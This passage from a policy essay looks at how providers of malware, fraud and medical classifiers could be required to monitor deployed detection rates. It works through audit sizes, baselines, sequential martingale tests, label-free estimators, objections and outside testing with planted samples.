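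An audit of all files together can miss a complete failure in a small group. Suppose hospitals send 2% of the files, and the detector starts missing all the malware in them. Total misses rise only from 1,000 to 1,180, and the expected number in the audit sample rises from 3.1 to 3.6. An audit that triggers an alarm at nine misses would detect the failure about 1% of the time. A separate sample of 1,000 unflagged hospital files would normally contain about one miss and would now contain about ten. But a provider with 50 such groups would need 50,000 labels to sample each group this way.

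### Which quantity to report

The audit counts misses, which can rise even if the detection rate stays the same. If malware became four times as common, a detector that still caught 90% of it would also miss 4,000 files a day. To estimate the detection rate, the provider has to combine the audit with the alerts that analysts confirm. On the bad day, analysts confirm 6,000 alerts, and the 12 misses in the audit sample suggest about 3,900 among all unflagged files. That gives a detection rate of about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 47% to 75%.

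A provider could raise its detection rate by flagging more files, so it would have to report the false-alarm rate as well. Both rates are averages over many kinds of input, and they can change when the mix does. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives an example with classes A, B and C. The classifier mistakes a quarter of the inputs in C for A, but none of those in B. When C grows from half to three quarters of the inputs outside A, the false-alarm rate for A rises from 12.5% to 18.75%, although the classifier treats each class as before.

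A user should still hear about such a rise, because the extra false alarms are real. But retraining on recent data may do little to fix a classifier that has always confused C with A. Reporting separate false-alarm rates for the main kinds of input, along with the share of each, would let the user see whether the detector or the mix of inputs had changed.

### Who fixes the baseline, and what counts as a fall

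Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, show how a provider could commit itself in advance. Before release, the provider measures the model's error on labelled data and chooses a tolerance, such as five percentage points. It later raises an alarm if

L > U + tolerance,

where U is an upper confidence bound on the original error and L is a lower confidence bound on the error in use. In one of their simulations with 1,000 labelled cases, U was about 2.5 points above the measured error, so the margin for error in the baseline was half as large as the tolerance itself.

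The commitment is weak if the provider can reset the baseline whenever it updates the detector. Five updates that each lose four points would lower a detection rate from 90% to 70% without ever exceeding a five-point tolerance. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the original baseline to stay in force until someone outside the company approves a new one. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow for a fixed limit, such as 80% accuracy, which updates can't lower. But a fixed limit gives no warning when a detector gets much worse and still stays above it. For example, a fall in the detection rate from 97% to 82% multiplies the misses by six without crossing an 80% limit. Combining a limit on the fall with a minimum rate would protect customers best.

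Legislators would also have to decide what providers must do when they have little evidence. Under Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, the monitor raises no alarm until the data show that performance has fallen. A provider that collects few labels will therefore rarely have to warn anyone, which gives it a reason not to collect more. The aviation principle is to warn unless the evidence rules out a dangerous error. If the minimum rate were 80%, this would often require a warning on a normal day. Three misses in a sample of 3,000 give a 95% confidence interval from 76% to 98%, which includes rates below the minimum. With six misses in 6,000, the interval starts at about 81%, and no warning is due. The aviation principle therefore gives providers a reason to collect more labels.

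### How soon the warning must come

A navigation receiver has six seconds to warn of an excessive error. For a detector that depends on audits, the delay includes the wait for the next audit, the time to label the sample, and any further audits needed if the first one misses the decline. The delay also depends on how far performance has fallen. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a method whose expected delay is shorter when the model's expected loss has increased more. With an alarm level of nine, a fall to 60% takes 1.2 audits to detect on average, and a fall to 80% takes about six.

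A single deadline for every fall would therefore be either too loose for large falls or impossible to meet for small ones. Legislators could instead specify the size of the fall, the time allowed to detect it and the required probability of detection. For instance, a provider might have to detect a fall from 90% to 60% within three weeks at least 95% of the time. Two weekly audits catch such a fall 98% of the time, which leaves a week for labelling. A regulator could check this calculation before the product goes on sale. Payment-fraud detectors couldn't meet such a deadline with ordinary labels, which arrive too late.

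### Why repeated checks need a different test

A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per audit adds up to a 20% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of weekly audits, and a 79% chance with daily ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem by running a standard test with a false-alarm limit of 10% on up to 1,000 random values from an unchanging distribution. The false-alarm rate stayed near the limit when they applied the test once, but soon exceeded it when they reapplied the test after each new value.

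Providers could solve this by dividing the permitted false-alarm probability among all the planned checks, but each check then needs stronger evidence. A test martingale lets the evidence accumulate instead. The monitor makes imaginary bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. It starts with a stake of 1, and its wealth after t checks is Mₜ. If nothing has changed, the monitor can't expect to gain, and Ville's inequality limits its luck:

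P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α.

An operator that accepts a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm therefore sets the alarm to go off when the wealth reaches 100, and can check as often as it likes.

In the malware audit, the bet could be that the expected number of misses has risen from 3 to 12. After an audit that finds x misses, the money at stake is multiplied by the ratio of the two Poisson probabilities:

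4ˣ · e^(−9).

Twelve misses multiply the money by about 2,070, but three multiply it by 0.008, so a monitor that bet everything in the first week would have almost nothing left after a few normal audits. To avoid this, it can divide its stake into 52 equal parts and start betting with one each week of the year.

Suppose the detector fails in week 30 and the next two audits each find 12 misses. The part of the martingale that starts that week grows from 1/52 to about 40 after the first audit and more than 80,000 after the second, which raises the alarm. For a failure of this size, the chance of an alarm is about 42% after one audit, at least 82% after two and at least 96% after three. The simple rule of nine misses is faster, with an 86% chance of an alarm at the first audit, but its risk of a false alarm during the year is 20%, compared with at most 1% for the martingale.

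The guarantee holds only if the odds are fair under the true baseline. If that baseline is five misses per audit but the provider assumed three, high counts occur more often than the odds allow for, and the chance of a false alarm during the year rises from at most 1% to more than 10%. Even with a correct baseline of three, if the expected number of misses rises only to six, a bet on 12 loses money in about 61% of audits and usually shrinks over time. A monitor that should also catch smaller declines therefore has to spread its stake over several possible increases.

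The regulator would have to say whether a rule limits the chance of ever having a false alarm or how often false alarms occur. Some operators may prefer to limit how often they occur, because a monitor that almost never gives a false alarm over many years may detect real declines in reliability more slowly than users need. Such a rule could, for example, require an average of at least five years between false alarms.

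### How well these tests work

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test did ignore many visible changes that left performance intact. They first tried it on a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They fed the network images in batches of 50 and checked whether its error had risen by more than 10%. Clean images caused no alarms, and neither did some of the distorted ones. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently did enough harm to cause an alarm, although it looks to a person like the mildest distortion. In a second experiment, on photographs with artificial fog, only the thickest of three levels was consistently harmful.

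When performance keeps changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas's basic test measures the average error since monitoring began. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses the same kind of average. A long period of good performance can then hide a recent failure. If 50 weekly audits find three misses each and every later one finds 12, the average doesn't exceed six until half a year after the failure. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any of them does. Legislators would need to require a similar method or state the period over which a provider may average.

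Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use two test martingales to find out what has changed as well as whether something has. One looks only at the inputs. The other looks at inputs and labels, and after an input shift it gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. They illustrate the idea with a sepsis model:

- If a hospital starts treating more young adults, whom the model already predicts well, only the input martingale reacts and no alarm is needed.
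- If it starts treating much older patients than those in the training data, both react.
- If a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the patients look the same but their outcomes differ, so only the martingale with labels reacts. This indicates concept drift.

The team then measured how many labelled cases each method needed to detect concept drift in three datasets. In the first two columns of results, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited to 1%. In the last two, false alarms are limited to an average of one in 20,000 cases.

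| Data | *WATCH*, 1% limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% limit | *WATCH*, average limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the 1% limit, the martingale was more than three times as fast. Under the looser limit, it was slightly faster on two datasets and no faster on bicycle rentals. These numbers don't carry over to malware or fraud, because the models in this comparison predicted quantities rather than looking for rare targets, and labels arrived immediately.

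An alarm from Podkopaev and Ramdas's test means that performance has become worse than the tolerance allows. An alarm from *WATCH* means that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, or that the inputs have shifted too far for the model to adapt, and neither change always harms performance. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test is slower but fits a duty to report *reduced* reliability better. A provider could use *WATCH*, which is faster, to decide when to investigate.

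Writing either method into law would be unwise. The first four versions of *WATCH* left out an assumption that one of its main theorems needs. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge this in the fifth version and report that it doesn't affect their experiments. Legislators could avoid such problems by specifying the error probabilities and leaving the choice of test to providers.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

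Because labels are expensive, providers may want to report an error rate estimated without labelling new inputs. One way to do this is average thresholded confidence, an estimator by Garg and colleagues. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 labelled old inputs wrong. The provider finds the confidence level below which exactly 50 of those inputs fall, say 0.7. If 120 of 1,000 new inputs have a confidence below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 12%.

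The method assumes that confidence below 0.7 will predict the number of errors in the new data as well as it did in the old. This assumption held fairly well for many of the shifts tested. One form of the estimator was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, but by 7 to 18 points on four collections with kinds of animals and objects absent from training.

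Garg and colleagues also show with a simplified model that the method overestimates accuracy if the feature that truly separates two classes becomes less pronounced. Malware authors try to cause this change when they imitate ordinary software. If the detector classifies their files as harmless with high confidence, the method counts those classifications as correct.

Even without an attacker, the method is too imprecise for rare targets. When the malware detector's misses quadrupled, its overall accuracy fell by only 0.3 points, which is less than half the estimator's average error on ImageNet.

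Newer methods also depend on assumptions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* describes a method that monitors disagreement between models. The method's guarantees hold only under certain conditions, and the share of failures it detected varied noticeably between runs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares two estimators for radar. One estimator's error grew as the mix of predicted labels shifted, while the other's mostly stayed below 0.1, or ten percentage points. That would still be too imprecise to enforce a ten-point limit.

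No such estimate can detect pure concept drift, so a regulator shouldn't accept one as proof that a detector still works. A provider could reasonably bring the next labelled audit forward if the estimated performance is poor.

### Who receives the warning, and what they do next

Workshop attendees asked when information should travel up the supply chain and when it should travel down. Users need a warning first because they rely on the outputs, but the provider is usually the only one who can find the cause and tell other customers. Pooling reports also makes small audits useful. A customer who labels 300 unflagged files should expect 0.3 misses on a normal day and 1.2 after the failure, and that difference is too small to notice. Ten customers together would give the provider a full sample of 3,000. Privacy law can limit this pooling, since logs may contain personal data that a company can't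 share without consent.

The right response depends on how strong the evidence is and how much harm a mistake would do. With weekly audits of 3,000 files, a provider could notify customers when it finds seven misses, which would cause about two false notices a year. It could reserve suspension for 12 misses, which would happen by chance about once in two centuries. For counts in between, it could send the affected kinds of file to a second detector or withhold "harmless" verdicts on them.

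Automatic suspension could also let attackers switch off a detector by deliberately causing enough errors to trigger it. Suspension should therefore require a human decision or start a fallback that is already in place.

### Objections to compulsory self-reporting

Few people have proposed exactly this duty. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues that better tests should be standard practice in healthcare, and Podkopaev and Ramdas want models to alert users instead of failing silently, but neither drafts a legal obligation. Opposition has also been indirect. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected to some reporting thresholds for automated vehicles but not to reporting itself, and the Federal Reserve defended letting banks choose their methods. The workshop attendees who complained about cost and competitive pressure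 are anonymous.

**Warnings could help attackers.** If a provider reports that its detector now misses files packed with a certain tool, malware authors learn which tool to use. But many of them can already find this out by testing their files against antivirus software. The risk is greater for fraud detectors and misuse classifiers, where attackers may lose an account with each failed attempt. Providers could tell customers and regulators that the detection rate has fallen below its limit and keep the technical details confidential until they have a fix. This would reduce the risk but not remove it, because attackers could still infer from a vague warning that now is a good time to try.

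**People ignore frequent alarms.** A hospital with 50 detectors, each audited weekly with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, would receive about 11 false warnings a year. If test martingales limited each detector's chance of a false alarm to 1% a year, the hospital would receive one every two years on average. The objection is therefore a reason to limit false alarms over the whole period of use, rather than to oppose warnings in general. It is a stronger objection to reporting declines that are real but small, which a tolerance would have to filter out.

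**Providers will choose lenient baselines.** A company whose detector catches 90% of malware could declare 70% and promise a warning if the rate falls to 60%. Publishing the baselines limits this only if customers can compare figures from the same test, because a company that declares 70% will then look worse than its competitors. Workshop attendees also mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people are under pressure to meet it. A provider could tune its detector to the kinds of file that audits usually contain. Having an outside body measure the baseline and regularly change the test files would address both problems, at some expense.

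**Small firms can't afford the labels.** An audit needs about the same number of labels whatever the size of the business, so a firm that scans 10,000 files a day would need the same 3,000 labels as one that scans a million. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) offers a partial solution, which is to sample more heavily where errors are likely and correct for this in the calculation. For the same number of labels, this gives more precise estimates than ordinary stratified sampling.

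Even simple stratification can help. Suppose 80% of the malware detector's misses are among the 5% of unflagged files with the highest scores. If the provider takes half its sample from those files and half from the rest, 3,000 labels estimate total misses as precisely as about 6,500 labels from a random sample. But if attackers learn to get very low scores, the additional misses will be among the files the provider samples at the lower rate. If all 3,000 additional misses on the bad day had low scores, the stratified estimate would be about 24% less precise than a random one. Marsigli also warns that the gains may shrink when the guess about where the errors are is badly wrong.

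Another option is to use cheaper substitute labels, which *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* suggests generating from rules of thumb, medical knowledge bases or other models. These labels can be wrong in the same cases as the detector, so someone would have to check a portion by hand. A firm that can't afford any of this could be allowed to state that its detector's current reliability is unconfirmed.

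**Once users know that a system must warn them, they may take the absence of a warning as proof that it works.** This would often be a mistake, because an audit of 3,000 files misses a fall to 80% five times out of six. The provider could instead send a regular statement, so that users would know nobody had checked if it stopped arriving. The statement would give the date of the last audit, the number of labels and the smallest decline the audit would probably have caught.

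### Testing from outside with planted samples

Most of these objections are about how companies would behave if they monitored themselves. An outside tester can avoid some of them by submitting known malicious files through the same channels ordinary customers use and counting how many the detector misses. Every planted file tests the detection rate, whereas only about one in 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged files is a miss.

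| | Random audit, 3,000 files | Planted test, 100 files |
|---|---|---|
| Misses expected at 90% detection | 3 | 10 |
| Misses expected at 60% detection | 12 | 40 |
| Alarm level | 9 | 20 |
| False alarm | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Catches a fall to 60% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Catches a fall to 80% | 16% | 54% |

Planted tests need no new labels, so they could also produce results for fraud detectors within days. But the tester can plant only malware that someone has already identified, so a detector can do well on the test while missing everything attackers wrote last week. A provider that recognises the test files can also make sure its detector catches them. Hospitals can't plant patients with sepsis, and replaying old records wouldn't reveal that today's patients are different.

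A random audit can find kinds of malware that nobody anticipated, but it requires access to customers' files, which usually only the provider has. The provider also has a conflict of interest, because it benefits from finding few misses. A regulator can limit the effect of this conflict by relabelling part of the sample. If the provider finds 12 misses and reports three, a recheck of 300 of the 3,000 files has a 61% chance of including at least one of the nine it concealed, and a recheck of 600 has an 87% chance. The regulator has to choose the files after the provider submits its labels, so that the provider can't know which ones will be checked.
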